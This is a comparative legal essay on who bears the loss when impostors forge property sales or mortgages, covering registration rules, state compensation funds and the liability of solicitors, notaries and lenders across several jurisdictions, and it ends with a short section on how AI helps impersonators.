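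Reid's claim of equal risk assumes that the choice of rule does not affect how many forgeries succeed. If buyers check sellers more carefully when their own title is at stake, the deferred rule should lead to fewer losses. This could happen because, as Reid points out, the danger is easier to detect under the deferred rule, since Buyer can investigate the seller, while Owner cannot investigate a forger who may appear ten years from now. Yet Reid doubts that countries choose their rules by carefully weighing such advantages, and thinks legal culture may matter more.

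Giving a court discretion does not avoid Reid's problem. In New Zealand, Owner loses the house when Buyer registers, but Buyer can then lose it if a court finds manifest injustice. Both titles are therefore partly insecure, and neither party can be sure of the outcome until the court decides.

### The $400,000 house in the three systems

The table assumes that Buyer, Second Buyer and Lender took proper care, and that whoever loses the house or mortgage can claim compensation.

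| What happens | England and Wales | Scotland | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer has moved in when Owner discovers the fraud | Buyer normally keeps the house. Owner is left with compensation. | Owner recovers the house. Buyer is left with compensation. | Buyer keeps the house unless Owner applies in time and proves manifest injustice. |
| Owner or Owner's tenant still lives there | Owner normally recovers the house. | Owner recovers the house. | Buyer starts with the stronger claim, but Owner's occupation supports an application. |
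| Second Buyer has bought the house and moved in | Second Buyer normally keeps it. | Second Buyer keeps it after the required year of possession. Before that, Owner recovers it. | Second Buyer keeps it. |
| Impostor forges a $300,000 mortgage in Owner's name | Owner normally gets the mortgage removed. Lender is left with compensation. | The mortgage is void. Lender is left with compensation. | The mortgage probably stays. Owner can use compensation to pay it off. |

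In England, Second Buyer is safer than the Act's unclear wording suggests. If Second Buyer's registration is not a mistake, the court has nothing to correct, and if it is a mistake, Second Buyer still gets the stronger protection as a registered owner in possession.

Lender's mortgage is more of a problem when Buyer signed it and a court then returns the house to Owner. In Scotland, the mortgage should fail because Buyer never owned the house. In New Zealand, Buyer owned the house when the mortgage took effect and the mortgage was genuine, so cancelling Buyer's registration might leave Owner with a $300,000 debt secured on the house. The court can attach conditions to its order, so it could perhaps require Buyer to use the compensation to repay Lender.

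### Fairness and predictability

The case for considering the facts is strongest when one party needs the house and the other wants only its value. If Owner has lived there for forty years and Buyer is a landlord who has never visited, returning the house to Owner and paying Buyer $400,000 leaves both reasonably well off. If Owner is the absent landlord and Buyer has raised children there, it makes more sense to leave Buyer in the house and pay Owner. A rule that always favours Owner or always favours Buyer will get one of these cases wrong.

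A court needs evidence to tell such cases apart, and the parties have to pay lawyers to present it. France-Hudson points out that Walker could defend his title successfully in New Zealand and still be considerably out of pocket. If he lost, his compensation would reflect the value of the land but would not cover the cost of defending his title or claiming the money. Two other New Zealand lawyers, Neil Campbell and Rod Thomas, suggest that some owners might be better off losing the land and taking compensation than paying to keep it.

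Predictable rules also help people settle disputes. If Owner and Buyer both know who will get the house, neither has much reason to pay for a trial. New Zealand has so few decisions, none of them restoring land after a forgery, that a lawyer there can say little about what counts as manifestly unjust except that the threshold is high.

England's approach seems the better compromise for homes. Possession is usually easier to prove than manifest injustice, and it reasonably indicates who would suffer more from losing the house. But a buyer can take possession without the owner's knowledge, so the test works less well for vacant land, which impostors often target. Scotland gives the owner of a vacant plot more protection because a buyer cannot secure the land just by building on it. Neither party has a home there before the fraud, so little would be lost if courts followed a fixed rule for such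 land and the party who didn't get it received money instead.

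## State compensation funds and who pays into them

Several of these rules leave an innocent person with money instead of a house. In most registration systems, that money comes from the state. Robert Torrens included a compensation fund in his original scheme because giving Buyer a secure title through registration can deprive Owner of the property. Owner receives $400,000 only if the fund's rules allow the claim and the fund has enough money to pay it, which California's fund did not in 1937.

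### Suing the forger first

Under the original provisions in New South Wales, people who had lost land generally had to go to court, often against whoever had caused the loss, before they could get compensation. A passage quoted in the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Torrens Title* (1996) compares this to a fire insurance policy that pays only after the homeowner has found and sued the arsonist. Some writers think the fund was hard to use because its main purpose was to calm lawyers who opposed the Torrens system, so nobody designed it to work like insurance.

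Ontario also treated its fund as a last resort. The Toronto property law site aaron.ca describes the Morra family, who needed a lawyer and 19 months to get a court order cancelling a fraudulent deed and mortgage on their home. The fund covered only what the family could not recover from the people responsible, even though whoever had taken the loan money had disappeared by the time they got the order.

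That is still the general rule in Ontario's Land Titles Act, but since 2006 the Act has offered some claimants earlier payment. A provincial minister told practicePRO (2009), a programme that helps Ontario lawyers avoid negligence claims, that homeowners and buyers of residential property no longer had to pursue the wrongdoer first. The groups listed in the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 53/07* (2007) include individuals who were the registered owners of the land. Once the fund has paid, the province takes over the claimant's right to sue.

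The NSW Commission recommended a similar arrangement, in which all claimants would apply directly to the Registrar-General, who ran the register. The Registrar-General would pay them and then pursue the wrongdoer, which the Commission thought a government office could do better than someone who had just lost a house. By 1996 the Registrar-General could settle claims of up to A$100,000 without a lawsuit, but a larger settlement needed a minister's approval.

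Time limits can also defeat a claim. Ontario gives claimants six years from the loss, so an absent owner could run out of time before learning of the forgery. The NSW Commission proposed only one year, but it would have started when the claimant became aware of the loss, and the Registrar-General or a court could have extended it.

### Careless claimants and mortgage lenders

Ontario pays nothing to claimants who caused or "substantially contributed to" the loss through their own neglect. The NSW Commission preferred to reduce the payment by the claimant's share of the blame, and to refuse it only to someone wholly responsible. If Buyer were 25% to blame for a $400,000 loss, the NSW proposal would pay $300,000. Ontario would pay either the full amount or nothing, depending on whether 25% counted as substantial. Ohio's statute, as published by FindLaw, is stricter than both and allows claims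 only by people who suffered the loss without negligence.

Ontario also requires buyers to show that they took reasonable steps to confirm that the seller was the registered owner. The Government of Ontario's *Order of the Director of Titles* (2007) suggests searching the title, visiting the property and looking at its listing history. An impostor selling a vacant plot through an estate agent could pass all these checks, since the title would be in order, the listing would look normal and there would be nobody on the land to ask. The requirement excludes buyers who did nothing, but it may not stop many frauds.

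The order suggested that lenders do more, by meeting the borrower in person, inspecting original photo identification and a second document, and comparing the loan application with the borrower's credit report and employment references.

Making those checks no longer entitles a lender to compensation. On August 28, 2026, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 296/26* (2026) closed the fund to mortgage lenders who lose their security because of a fraudulent document, unless they had already applied. The Act also bars insurers from recovering their payouts from the fund, so a lender's title insurer cannot pass the loss on to the public.

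Ontario and England now differ on whether the state compensates a lender for a forged mortgage. If an impostor mortgages a house in the owner's name, the owner keeps it free of the mortgage in both places. An English lender can then claim state compensation, as Swift 1st did, while an Ontario lender bears the loss or claims on its own insurance.

The new rule matters less when Impostor sells the house to Buyer. Owner recovers the house, and Buyer can still claim on the fund. If the fund pays Buyer the full $400,000, Buyer can repay Lender. Lender risks a loss only if Buyer does not qualify for compensation, perhaps because Buyer was careless, and cannot repay the loan from other money.

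The old rule gave lenders a reason to carry out the checks the province listed, whereas the new rule encourages any check that costs less than the fraud it prevents, including checks the province has not thought of. The new rule is hard on a lender that does everything properly and is still deceived by a skilled impostor, but lenders can buy insurance and spread the cost over many loans.

### How much a claimant receives

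If land prices have changed since the fraud, compensation can depend heavily on the valuation date. In the California case *Gill v. Johnson*, Thomas Gill and his wife had paid $31,400 for land in 1918 and lost it in 1927, when it was worth $48,000. The state argued that they should get only $31,400, the amount they had already won in a judgment against the man responsible. Presiding Justice Barnard awarded them $48,000 because the statute entitled them to the land's market value when they lost it.

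Suppose the $400,000 house is worth $500,000 when Owner recovers it from Buyer. Under California's rule, Buyer could claim $500,000, whereas a title insurance policy would usually pay no more than the purchase price. Under immediate indefeasibility, the same rule could undercompensate Owner. Owner loses title on the day Buyer registers, so a strict reading would give Owner $400,000 even if Owner discovered the forgery years later, when a similar house cost $500,000.

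Ontario's statute refers to "just compensation" and lets the Director of Titles, who runs the system, set the amount, subject to appeal. It caps compensation for mining land by valuing the land at no more than twice what the first owner paid the Crown. The NSW Commission recommended applying the ordinary rules for damages and interest. In England, compensation can exceed the claimant's original outlay, as it did for Swift 1st.

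Legal costs can add a good deal to a claim. HM Land Registry's five fraud and forgery payments in 2025–26 included £153,798 in costs, an average of about £31,000 per claim. Ontario's fund may also reimburse reasonable legal costs, according to the Government of Ontario's *Compensation for loss from the Land Titles Assurance Fund*.

### Fraud and compensation figures for England and Wales

The 2024–25 fraud figures below come from an HM Land Registry blog post, and the rest come from its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026).

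| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to create or update the register | 4,429,092 | 4,615,622 |
| Fraudulent applications | 86 identified | 63 prevented |
| Value involved in the frauds stopped | More than £59 million | More than £63 million |
| Fraud and forgery claims paid | 4 | 5 |
| Amount paid on those claims | £398,964 | £932,886 |
| Amount paid on all claims | £1,623,932 | £2,441,709 |

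In 2024–25, about one application in 51,500 was identifiably fraudulent. Payments for fraud and forgery more than doubled in 2025–26 because of a single forged transfer, which cost £580,183. The other four claims that year cost about £353,000 in total, less than the four paid in 2024–25. With so few claims, an increase caused by one expensive house can look like a trend.

When staff stop a fraudulent application, the register stays correct and there is usually nothing to compensate. The payments arise from forgeries that got through, often in earlier years. Swift 1st's claim, for example, reached the Court of Appeal nine years after the forgery. Comparing the four payments with the 86 fraudulent applications therefore does not show that about 5% of forgers succeeded.

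The payments also do not measure everything that victims lose, because the indemnity covers only losses from mistakes in the register. In the Kensington case described earlier, staff kept the forged mortgage off the register, but the lender had already paid out. The registry can therefore count a fraud as prevented even though a lender has lost heavily.

In 2025–26 HM Land Registry received nine new fraud claims, which the claimants valued at just over £6 million. It will probably pay less than that, because it settled the claims of all kinds that it paid that year for about 42% of their maximum recorded value. It also closed two fraud claims, valued at £985,000, without paying anything.

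The registry has set aside £9.6 million in its accounts for claims it has already received and £33.7 million for unreported errors in the register. The second figure covers clerical mistakes as well as forgeries and is projected from past claims. The registry's more extreme scenarios for it range from £18.8 million to £49.4 million.

### Fees, taxes and the size of the fund

Compensation in England and Wales costs little when spread across everyone who uses the register. Payments in 2025–26 came to about 53p for each application to create or update an entry, including 20p for fraud and forgery. Users paid £473.5 million in registration fees that year, nearly 200 times the cost of all claims.

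HM Land Registry passed those fees to the government's general account rather than to a separate compensation fund, and the Treasury financed the indemnity. Since April 2026 the registry has been able to keep fee income to cover its running costs, but the Treasury still funds changes in the amount set aside for claims. A year of unusually high claims would therefore be a problem for the public finances, but victims do not depend on a fund that could run out.

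Ontario has a separate fund, which held only $570,571.99 in August 2016, according to the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 1993/2016* (2016). A single $400,000 payment would have used 70% of that. But the Act requires the province to add public money whenever the balance falls below $1 million, and the government added $3 million that December.

Making a fund easier to use may make it more expensive. The Government of Ontario's *Land Titles Assurance Fund decisions* (2014) lists three claims that the fund paid without written reasons in 2006, for about $394,000, and 28 in 2007, for about $1.8 million. The increase followed the 2006 reform, which let some claimants apply without suing first. Some of it may have been a backlog, though, because the number fell to eight in 2008. The list also mixes fraud with other errors.

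### How one judgment emptied California's fund

California voters adopted a new Torrens law in 1914. Owners who chose to register their land paid 0.1% of its assessed value into an assurance fund. They paid only once, at first registration, so the fund collected nothing more when the land later changed hands or rose in value.

In 1917 a landowner named Austin applied to register a property in Imperial County that was subject to a $55,000 trust deed, a form of mortgage. He asked the court to cancel the trust deed, and the court did so after receiving a false sworn statement that its holder had been notified. Austin transferred the land to Thomason, who sold it to the Gills two months after the first registration. The holder of the trust deed sued a week later and eventually won, and the Gills lost the land.

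The Gills then claimed on the fund. The state argued that they had been negligent in not investigating Austin's registration. Barnard replied that the statute encouraged buyers to rely on the certificate of title, and that an investigation would have found only court papers that looked regular. The case went through four appeals before the Gills won in 1937, ten years after losing the land.

The California State Lands Commission's *Report on Land Title Law of California* (1953) confirms the common account that this one judgment, for $48,000 plus 7% interest, exhausted the fund. At a contribution rate of 0.1%, it took contributions on $48 million worth of newly registered land to cover the award before interest. The fraud, however, was a false statement to a court at first registration, not a forged transfer.

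The judgment left the fund in deficit, and it no longer gave owners of registered land any financial protection. Owners across the state registered only four new properties between 1937 and 1949. About 79,000 parcels remained in the system, which cost the public more than $100,000 a year to run. In 1950 voters approved a law that let owners withdraw their land, and owners were soon withdrawing about 2,000 parcels a year.

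By June 1952 the deficit, including interest, was only $7,921.21, or about ten cents for each registered parcel. Such a small deficit suggests that the immediate problem was fixable, although paying it off would not have made the fund large enough for the next big claim. The legislature could not raise the fees on its own, because the law had come from a ballot initiative and any amendment needed another statewide vote. The Commission recommended either abolishing the system or creating a new one with a charge on every later transfer, a limit on each claim, and no cover for errors at first registration.

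California's experience is a warning about small funds with no public money to support them, but it does not show that Torrens registration was unworkable in America. The Commission described Massachusetts as outstanding for its land title laws, and Ohio law still provided for an assurance fund in 2024.

### Compensation funds and title insurance

In the year California's fund collapsed, Cushman (1937), in *Torrens Titles and Title Insurance*, asked whether Pennsylvania should adopt Torrens registration or keep its recording system and encourage more people to buy title insurance. The main advantage of a fund for owners is that they don't have to buy anything. It can protect someone who bought a house in 1985 or owns a vacant plot, and who probably doesn't have American title insurance against a later forgery. Title insurance is better for an Ontario lender, who can no longer use the fund,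 and for a buyer who might struggle to prove they took reasonable care.

Ontario's government says it can usually return the title and decide on compensation within 90 days if everyone cooperates. In Alberta, claimants must give three months' notice, and the Government of Alberta's *Land titles assurance fees* strongly recommends hiring a lawyer because fraud claims tend to be complex.

Disputes still take time. Another aaron.ca article describes a Toronto couple who learned in early 2024, from a tax bill in their daughter's name, that they were no longer listed as the owners of their home. They sued everyone involved, including the mortgage lender and the lawyer who handled the transaction. An insurer with a duty to defend would pay the owner's lawyer from the start, whereas a fund that reimburses legal costs may leave the owner to pay first.

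The effect on checking is less clear. A title insurer pays claims out of its own revenue, so it has a direct financial reason to look for impostors, while a registry's managers spend public money and may feel less pressure to avoid claims. But an insurer can only refuse to insure a sale, whereas a registry can refuse to register the transfer. HM Land Registry's record suggests this power is valuable, even if some of the £63 million would have been safe anyway.

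The NSW Commission considered asking private companies to insure registered titles, or making owners responsible for their own insurance. It rejected both in favour of an improved state guarantee, which most of the people it consulted strongly supported. That seems the right choice for owners, provided they can claim directly and the government backs the fund, because owners cannot prevent the fraud and many would never think to insure against it.

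The case for compensating lenders and other professionals is weaker, because they deal with the impostor and can ask for better evidence. When the state pays for their mistakes, it often fails to get the money back. In 2025–26, HM Land Registry recovered £112,192 from those responsible for losses, less than 5% of what it paid out that year.

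## Liability of lawyers, notaries, agents and lenders who accept an impostor

A forger must pass checks by lawyers, notaries, estate agents, settlement agents and lenders. When one of them accepts an impostor, a victim may be able to sue for the loss, and a compensation fund that has paid the victim may be able to recover its money. These professionals are easier to find than the forger, and many carry insurance. In England, they can be liable even if they did their job properly.

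### Two London sales

In 2018 the Court of Appeal decided *P&P Property v Owen White & Catlin* and *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* together. In each case an impostor had sold a London property to a company for more than £1 million and disappeared with the money. *Who Do You Think You Are Kidding?*, by the barrister Nic Taggart (2018), describes the warning signs that the sellers' solicitors missed.

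Clifford Harper had owned a property in Hammersmith since 1989 and let it to tenants. In November 2013 an impostor using his name hired the solicitors Owen White & Catlin, first to borrow £800,000 against the property and then to sell it. He showed the solicitor a passport in person. But an electronic search could not match him to his address, and his signatures on the sale forms differed from the one in the passport. The estate agents, Winkworth, knew the real Harper well, yet they left the identity checks to the solicitors. The buyer, P&P, paid £1.03 million, most of which went to Dubai. Five weeks later the real Harper visited the property and found P&P's builders stripping it out.

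In September 2014 another impostor, posing as David Haeems, offered an empty property in Earl's Court for £1.1 million. He said he was getting divorced and wanted to complete the sale in three days. His solicitors, Mary Monson, never met him and accepted copies of a television licence and a driving licence less than two weeks old, both showing the address of a flat in another part of London. The money from the buyer, Dreamvar, went through a second law firm to China. When Dreamvar applied for registration, HM Land Registry asked how the solicitors had identified the seller. It then contacted the real Haeems within three days, which exposed the fraud.

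Neither buyer had become the registered owner, so Harper and Haeems kept their properties. Because the register had been correct throughout, the state's indemnity did not cover the buyers, who had to try to recover their money from the professionals.

### Which claims succeeded

| Claim | Against whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Both sellers' solicitors, and Winkworth | Failed |
| Negligence | Dreamvar's own solicitors, Mishcon de Reya | Failed at trial |
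| Breach of warranty of authority | Owen White & Catlin, and Winkworth | Failed |
| Breach of undertaking | Both sellers' solicitors | Succeeded |
| Breach of trust | Both sellers' solicitors, and Mishcon | Succeeded |

The negligence claims against the sellers' side failed because a seller's solicitor normally owes the buyer no duty of care. The solicitor acts for one party to the bargain and depends on that party for information. English money laundering rules require solicitors and estate agents to check their clients' identity, but Lord Justice Patten held that a fraud victim cannot sue a firm for breaking those rules.

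A warranty of authority is an agent's implied promise that the person they claim to represent has authorised them to act. An agent who breaks it can be liable without being careless. Winkworth made no such promise about the real owner because they had only passed on what a man calling himself Harper had told them. Owen White & Catlin, however, signed the contract for the seller, which Patten treated as a promise that the real Harper had authorised the sale. P&P still lost because its solicitor had not relied on the signature. He had assumed that a respectable firm would have checked its client.

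P&P and Dreamvar had more success with claims based on the firms' express promises. Both sales followed the Law Society's Code for Completion by Post, a set of standard terms for exchanging money and documents at a distance. Under the Code, the seller's solicitor undertakes to have "the seller's authority to receive the purchase money on completion" (Sandells and Broomfield, 2018, *P&P Property Limited v Owen White & Catlin LLP*). Patten held that only the true owner could give that authority, so both sellers' solicitors had broken the undertaking.

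The trust claims depended on the meaning of "completion". A solicitor holds the buyer's money on trust and may release it only when the sale completes. The leading authority was *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc v Markandan And Uddin A Firm* (Go Legal, 2024), in which a bank had sued its own solicitors for paying out a mortgage loan in a sham sale. Lord Justice Rimer ruled that swapping real money for "worthless forgeries" was "not completion at all". The sellers' solicitors in the 2018 cases argued that, under the Code, completion happened as soon as the money reached them. Patten ruled that both sides' solicitors needed a genuine completion before releasing the money, so all three firms had released it without authority.

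If the $400,000 house were in England and each side had a solicitor, Buyer could sue either solicitor for the full price, provided the fraud was discovered before registration. Lender could sue the solicitor who released its $300,000. Together they could not recover more than $400,000, because Buyer would have to use most of any payment to repay the loan.

### Why Dreamvar's innocent solicitors had to pay

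Liability for breach of trust does not depend on fault, but section 61 of the Trustee Act 1925 lets a court excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably and "ought fairly to be excused". Owen White & Catlin's checks were too poor for it to qualify. Mishcon had acted honestly and reasonably, but the trial judge refused to excuse it and ordered it to pay about £1 million.

Legal Futures' report on *Dreamvar* quotes the judge's reasons for not excusing Mishcon. The firm's insurance covered the whole loss, and even without insurance it could absorb the loss far more easily than Dreamvar. Mishcon had also been better placed to consider the risk of fraud and seek extra protection. The judge believed that Dreamvar had nobody else to recover from, because he had ruled that Mary Monson was not liable. He said that if Mary Monson had been liable, he would have excused Mishcon to the extent of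 that liability.

The Court of Appeal found Mary Monson liable but still refused, by two to one, to excuse Mishcon. Patten thought giving Dreamvar a second firm to sue did not make Mishcon any more deserving. The two firms could settle their shares in contribution proceedings, in which a court divides a loss among those liable for it.

Lady Justice Gloster dissented. She thought the fault lay mainly with Mary Monson, noted that nobody had suggested its insurance was inadequate, and saw no reason to prolong the case with further litigation. Dreamvar had made a commercial investment, and she did not think a court should favour one business over another because only one was insured. Sandells and Broomfield also doubted that insurance should "tip the scales", and warned that rising premiums could drive small firms out of the market. The law firm CMS, in *Solicitors’ PI*, called the decision surprising.

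The criticism is partly right. Mishcon would have been in breach of trust for releasing the money even if it had been uninsured. Its insurance mattered when the court decided whether to excuse the breach. Excusing it would have put the loss back on Dreamvar, which was just as innocent and had paid Mishcon to look after its money, so the court needed some reason to choose between them. But on the judge's reasoning, a struggling sole practitioner who had done the same work might have had a better chance of being excused, which is hard to justify to Mishcon.

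Patten's answer to this was contribution, under which the firms eventually divide the loss according to fault. The buyer's solicitor has to pursue the careless firm and bear the risk that it cannot pay. This is considerably better for a family that has lost its savings than having to do so itself. RPC's *Dreamvar and identity fraud in conveyancing transactions* (2018) summarises the outcome as sharing the loss between the two sides' solicitors.

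It is less clear that the decision makes buyers' solicitors better at stopping fraud, because they rarely meet the seller. After the decision, many started asking the seller's solicitors to guarantee their client's identity. Taggart thinks these requests achieve little. The seller's solicitors can refuse or add a disclaimer, and if the request becomes routine, the buyer will struggle to prove that anyone relied on the answer. An evasive answer can make things worse for the buyer's solicitor, who has a duty to follow it up.

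Solicitors may also try to avoid the liability by contract. Field Court Chambers' *Dreamvar (UK) Ltd v Mishcon de Reya (a firm) and another* explains that the trial judge implied a term requiring a genuine completion because Mishcon's terms did not specify when it could release the money. Clyde & Co's *Property Fraud* (2025), which still treats *Dreamvar* as the leading case, suggests that firms consider specifying in their terms of business when they can release money. If a court upheld a term allowing payment against documents that merely looked genuine, the loss would return to Buyer, who probably would not have noticed the wording.

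### Australian lenders who skip the identity check

An Australian lender that accepts an impostor can lose its mortgage. This is a significant exception to immediate indefeasibility, which used to protect even careless lenders. *Indefeasibility* (Weir, 2007) gives the example of *Grgic v ANZ* (1994), in which a landowner's son took a friend to the bank to pose as his father. The friend signed a mortgage over the father's land to secure a loan to the son. The court accepted that the bank's staff could have been more careful, but held that carelessness was not fraud, so the mortgage stood.

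Queensland changed its law in 2006 because mortgages signed by impostors were leading to claims on public money. Under section 11A of its Land Title Act 1994, a lender must take reasonable steps to ensure that the person signing the mortgage is, or is about to become, the registered owner. If someone else signed and the lender cannot prove that it took those steps, section 185(1A) denies it an indefeasible mortgage. The lender may also lose any right to state compensation.

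Since November 2011, section 56C of New South Wales' *Real Property Act 1900* has similarly provided that the Registrar-General may cancel a fraudulent mortgage if the lender failed to take reasonable steps to check the borrower's identity. Victoria imposes the duty through section 87A of its *Transfer of Land Act 1958* (Gadens, *Mortgagees and verifying mortgagors identities*, 2020). According to Mondaq, South Australia and Western Australia adopted similar requirements before Victoria did.

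*Forged Mortgages and Queensland's Careless Mortgagee Exception to Indefeasibility* (Backstrom, 2011) describes the first case to test Queensland's rule, *Commonwealth Bank v Perrin*. A husband borrowed more than A$10 million and gave the bank mortgages over the family home, which his wife alone owned. The court found that her signatures were forged, and the bank admitted that it had not taken reasonable steps to identify the signer. The bank argued that she should still pay half the debt because she had let the certificate of title leave her solicitor's safekeeping. The court held that it had no power to burden her land with a debt she had never agreed to. The bank lost the mortgages and could not claim compensation from the state.

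Suppose an impostor borrows $300,000 by forging a mortgage in a homeowner's name. Under the Australian rule, if the lender did not check the impostor's identity properly, the owner keeps the house free of the mortgage and the lender loses the $300,000. If the lender did everything required and was still fooled by an excellent forgery, the mortgage normally stands and the owner has to seek compensation. Ontario now refuses compensation to lenders whether or not they were careful.

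Queensland also limits what a careful lender can collect. If the defrauded owner would otherwise be entitled to compensation, section 189A caps the lender's interest at two percentage points above the official cash rate and excludes the costs of selling the property. The minister who introduced the reform described a forged mortgage for A$100,000 at 8% interest a month, which is A$8,000 a month. Under the August 2007 cap, the lender would have earned A$8,500 in a year on the same loan.

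Weir objects that this punishes lenders who have done nothing wrong and fits poorly with a system in which they are supposed to rely on the register. He has a point about the costs of sale, which any lender might incur. The interest cap seems fairer, because a lender can still recover the principal and, as Weir accepts, the cap may make little difference to mainstream banks.

A larger gap in the identity rules is that they protect Owner much less from a forged sale than from a forged mortgage. When Impostor sells the house, Buyer is the borrower and really is about to become the registered owner, so Lender can check Buyer's identity perfectly without learning anything about Impostor. An accomplice who registers as the buyer under their own name would pass the same check.

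### Notaries and estate agents in Maine

Because American recorders check so little themselves, much depends on the notary. Under Maine's rules, as set out by the Maine State Legislature's commission, the notary must determine that the person signing is who they claim to be. The notary can rely on knowing the signer personally, on a passport, driving licence or other suitable government document, or on the sworn word of a witness whose identity the notary has established. A notary who has doubts may ask for more evidence.

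Maine does not require an official stamp or a journal entry for a paper deed signed in the notary's presence. If Owner challenges the deed two years later, there may be no record of which identity document the notary checked.

Maine's rules for remote notarisation are stricter. The notary and signer must be able to see and hear each other live, through a system the Secretary of State has approved. Unless the notary knows the signer or uses a witness, the signer must pass at least two kinds of identity check. These can include validating an identity document, scanning a face or fingerprint, verifying a digital certificate, or asking questions based on public or private records. The notary must keep a journal and store a recording of the session for at least ten years.

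The commission did not recommend changing the remote notarization rules, partly because it had no evidence that any known Maine fraud involved a notary who followed them. This is only limited reassurance, because nobody collects statewide figures on these frauds. The two-check rule could also offer less protection than it suggests when a document check is paired with questions drawn from the owner's records, since an impostor who already has the owner's birth date and Social Security number may be able to answer them.

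Notary liability works only if there is a real notary to hold responsible, and forgers often invent one. In the American Land Title Association's 2024 survey, 31% of title companies said fraudsters at least somewhat commonly used a real notary's credentials without consent, and 22% said complicit notaries were at least somewhat common. A notary whose stamp a forger has copied is another victim. A complicit notary is clearly liable, but collecting from one may be no easier than collecting from the forger.

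A real but careless notary may not have $400,000 either. Many states require notaries to have a surety bond. The bonding company pays victims of the notary's misconduct up to a fixed limit, then reclaims the money from the notary. California's $15,000 bond would cover less than 4% of Buyer's loss, and Maine requires no bond. Maine's Secretary of State can suspend or revoke a notary's commission, but has no direct authority over lawyers and court officials who notarise documents.

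Estate agents in Maine face similar discipline. Even without a specific rule on identity checks, the Real Estate Commission, which licenses agents, could punish an agent for gross negligence or incompetence by imposing a penalty of up to $2,000 per violation or by suspending or revoking the agent's licence. As of late 2025 it had not received a complaint about an agent's part in such a fraud. These penalties might make agents more careful, but they would not repay Buyer. The English agents in *P&P* were also not liable to the buyer, although the trial judge had called the Winkworth agent's conduct "wholly inadequate".

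### HM Land Registry's shield for conveyancers

When the state compensates the victim of a fraudulent transaction entered on the English register, the registry can try to recover the money from the conveyancers involved (the solicitors and other professionals who handle property sales). HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 81* traces this power to paragraph 10 of Schedule 8 to the Land Registration Act 2002. In 2001 the registry assured Parliament that it would use the power only against people who had been fraudulent or negligent.

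A careful firm's liability can therefore depend on when the fraud is discovered. If it is discovered the day before registration, Buyer can sue the firm for breach of trust, as Dreamvar did. If it is discovered the day after, Buyer may keep the house or receive state compensation, and the registry will not pursue a firm that took proper care.

Since March 2021, conveyancers have been able to know in advance which identity checks count as proper care. HM Land Registry's *Homebuyers can now use their mobile phone to prove their identity* announced an optional digital identity standard with a "Safe Harbour". If a conveyancer meets the standard and the client still turns out to be an impostor, the registry will not seek to recover its money from the conveyancer on the ground that the identity checks were inadequate.

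The standard has four requirements:

1. The client must have a document with a secure electronic chip, such as a biometric passport.
2. An identity-checking company must read the chip and confirm that the issuing authority's digital signature is genuine. A photograph of the passport is not enough.
3. The company must compare the photo on the chip with live images of the client. Its system must be able to detect attempts to deceive it, such as an animated 3D face on a hijacked device. It may wrongly match two people no more than 0.01% of the time.
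4. A conveyancer acting for a seller or borrower must also connect that person to the property with two further pieces of evidence, such as a recent utility bill and an insurance policy for the house.

This standard is far more demanding than the checks in *Dreamvar*. The impostor's photocopied licences would have failed its first requirement. Some respondents to the registry's consultation complained that it required more than money laundering law did, according to Legal Futures' *Conveyancers offered digital ID check 'safe harbour'*. The safe harbour gives firms a reason to accept the extra work. It also costs the state little at present, because the registry recovers only a small share of the compensation it pays.

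### When a forger can beat the approved check

A fixed standard is easier to follow than a general duty to be careful, but it can discourage firms from doing more than it requires. Suppose forgers learn to beat the face check, perhaps with a deepfake (realistic fake video made with AI). A conveyancer could prevent an average of £200 in fraud losses by spending £50 to track down the owner independently. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a court might decide that a reasonable firm would have spent the £50 once the weakness was widely known. A firm shielded by the fixed standard can save the £50 and leave the Treasury to bear the £200 loss.

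The 0.01% limit on the face check covers how often the system confuses one face with another, not how often a determined forger will succeed. The fourth requirement may be easier to beat than the face check. A passport chip can prove that a client is called David Haeems, but only the supporting papers connect him with the David Haeems who owns the property. Utility bills and bank statements have no chip, so a forger could pair fake ones with a genuine passport belonging to an accomplice who has the same name as the owner.

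HM Land Registry limits this protection by requiring conveyancers to stay alert after the check. A firm does not meet the standard if its conveyancer has a reasonable doubt about the client or the checks and does not resolve it. Owen White & Catlin would have struggled to claim protection, given the conflicting signatures and the failed address search. The condition works well against clumsy fraud but is less effective against a forgery that raises no suspicion, unless general knowledge that criminals had beaten a particular system were enough to create a reasonable doubt about it.

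Australia also treats a lender who follows prescribed identity checks as having taken reasonable care, and those checks now include meeting the borrower face to face. Mondaq's *Changes to verification of identity requirements for mortgagors of land in NSW* dates that requirement to January 2015 in New South Wales, and Bright Law's *Face-to-face verification of identity of mortgagors* dates Queensland's to March 2016. The interviewer must see current original documents and judge whether the borrower bears a "reasonable likeness" to the photographs. Meeting in person stops a forger who can only appear on a screen, but the interviewer may miss a well-made fake passport that a chip reader would reject.

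New South Wales also lets the Registrar-General cancel a fraudulent mortgage if the lender had actual or constructive notice that the borrower was not the owner. Constructive notice includes what the lender would have discovered by making proper enquiries, so a lender that completes the approved steps but ignores other evidence can still lose the mortgage.

English conveyancers have another reason to stay careful. The registry promises not to claim against a firm that followed the standard, but the buyer can still sue that firm if it released the money in a sham sale. The buyer has less reason to sue if the fraud emerges after registration. A forger who hides the fraud until then therefore also makes it less likely that the seller's solicitor will have to pay.

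## What AI changes for someone impersonating an owner

The lawyers, notaries and agents who deal with an impostor often see only emails, copies of identity documents and perhaps a face on a video call. AI makes all of these easier to fake. But the impostor still needs a buyer with money, a way to collect the payment, and enough time before the owner finds out. AI helps much less with these, so they probably limit how many forged transfers succeed.

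### Finding a target and writing to the agent

An impostor usually starts with public records. According to ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud* (2024), title companies generally see more attempts in counties where anyone can search land records online for free than in counties that require an account. The FBI's June warning, *Protect Your Property from Illegal Sales Through Parcel Owner Impersonation* (2026), lists other sources of owners' details, including data brokers, phishing and purchases from hackers.

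None of this requires AI, but software that can read thousands of records and match them with other information saves hours of work. Brian Maughan of the title insurer Fidelity National Financial told Inman (2026), a property news site, that AI also makes it easier to compile a convincing backstory about an owner.

The FBI warns about sellers who communicate only by email, text or internet phone numbers. A language model can answer an agent's questions promptly and help one person keep several sales going at once. It can also write fluent messages, so clumsy English no longer gives an impostor away. AI probably saves impostors the most labour here, but this use is also the hardest to measure, because an agent can't tell who or what wrote an email.

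### Voice and video calls

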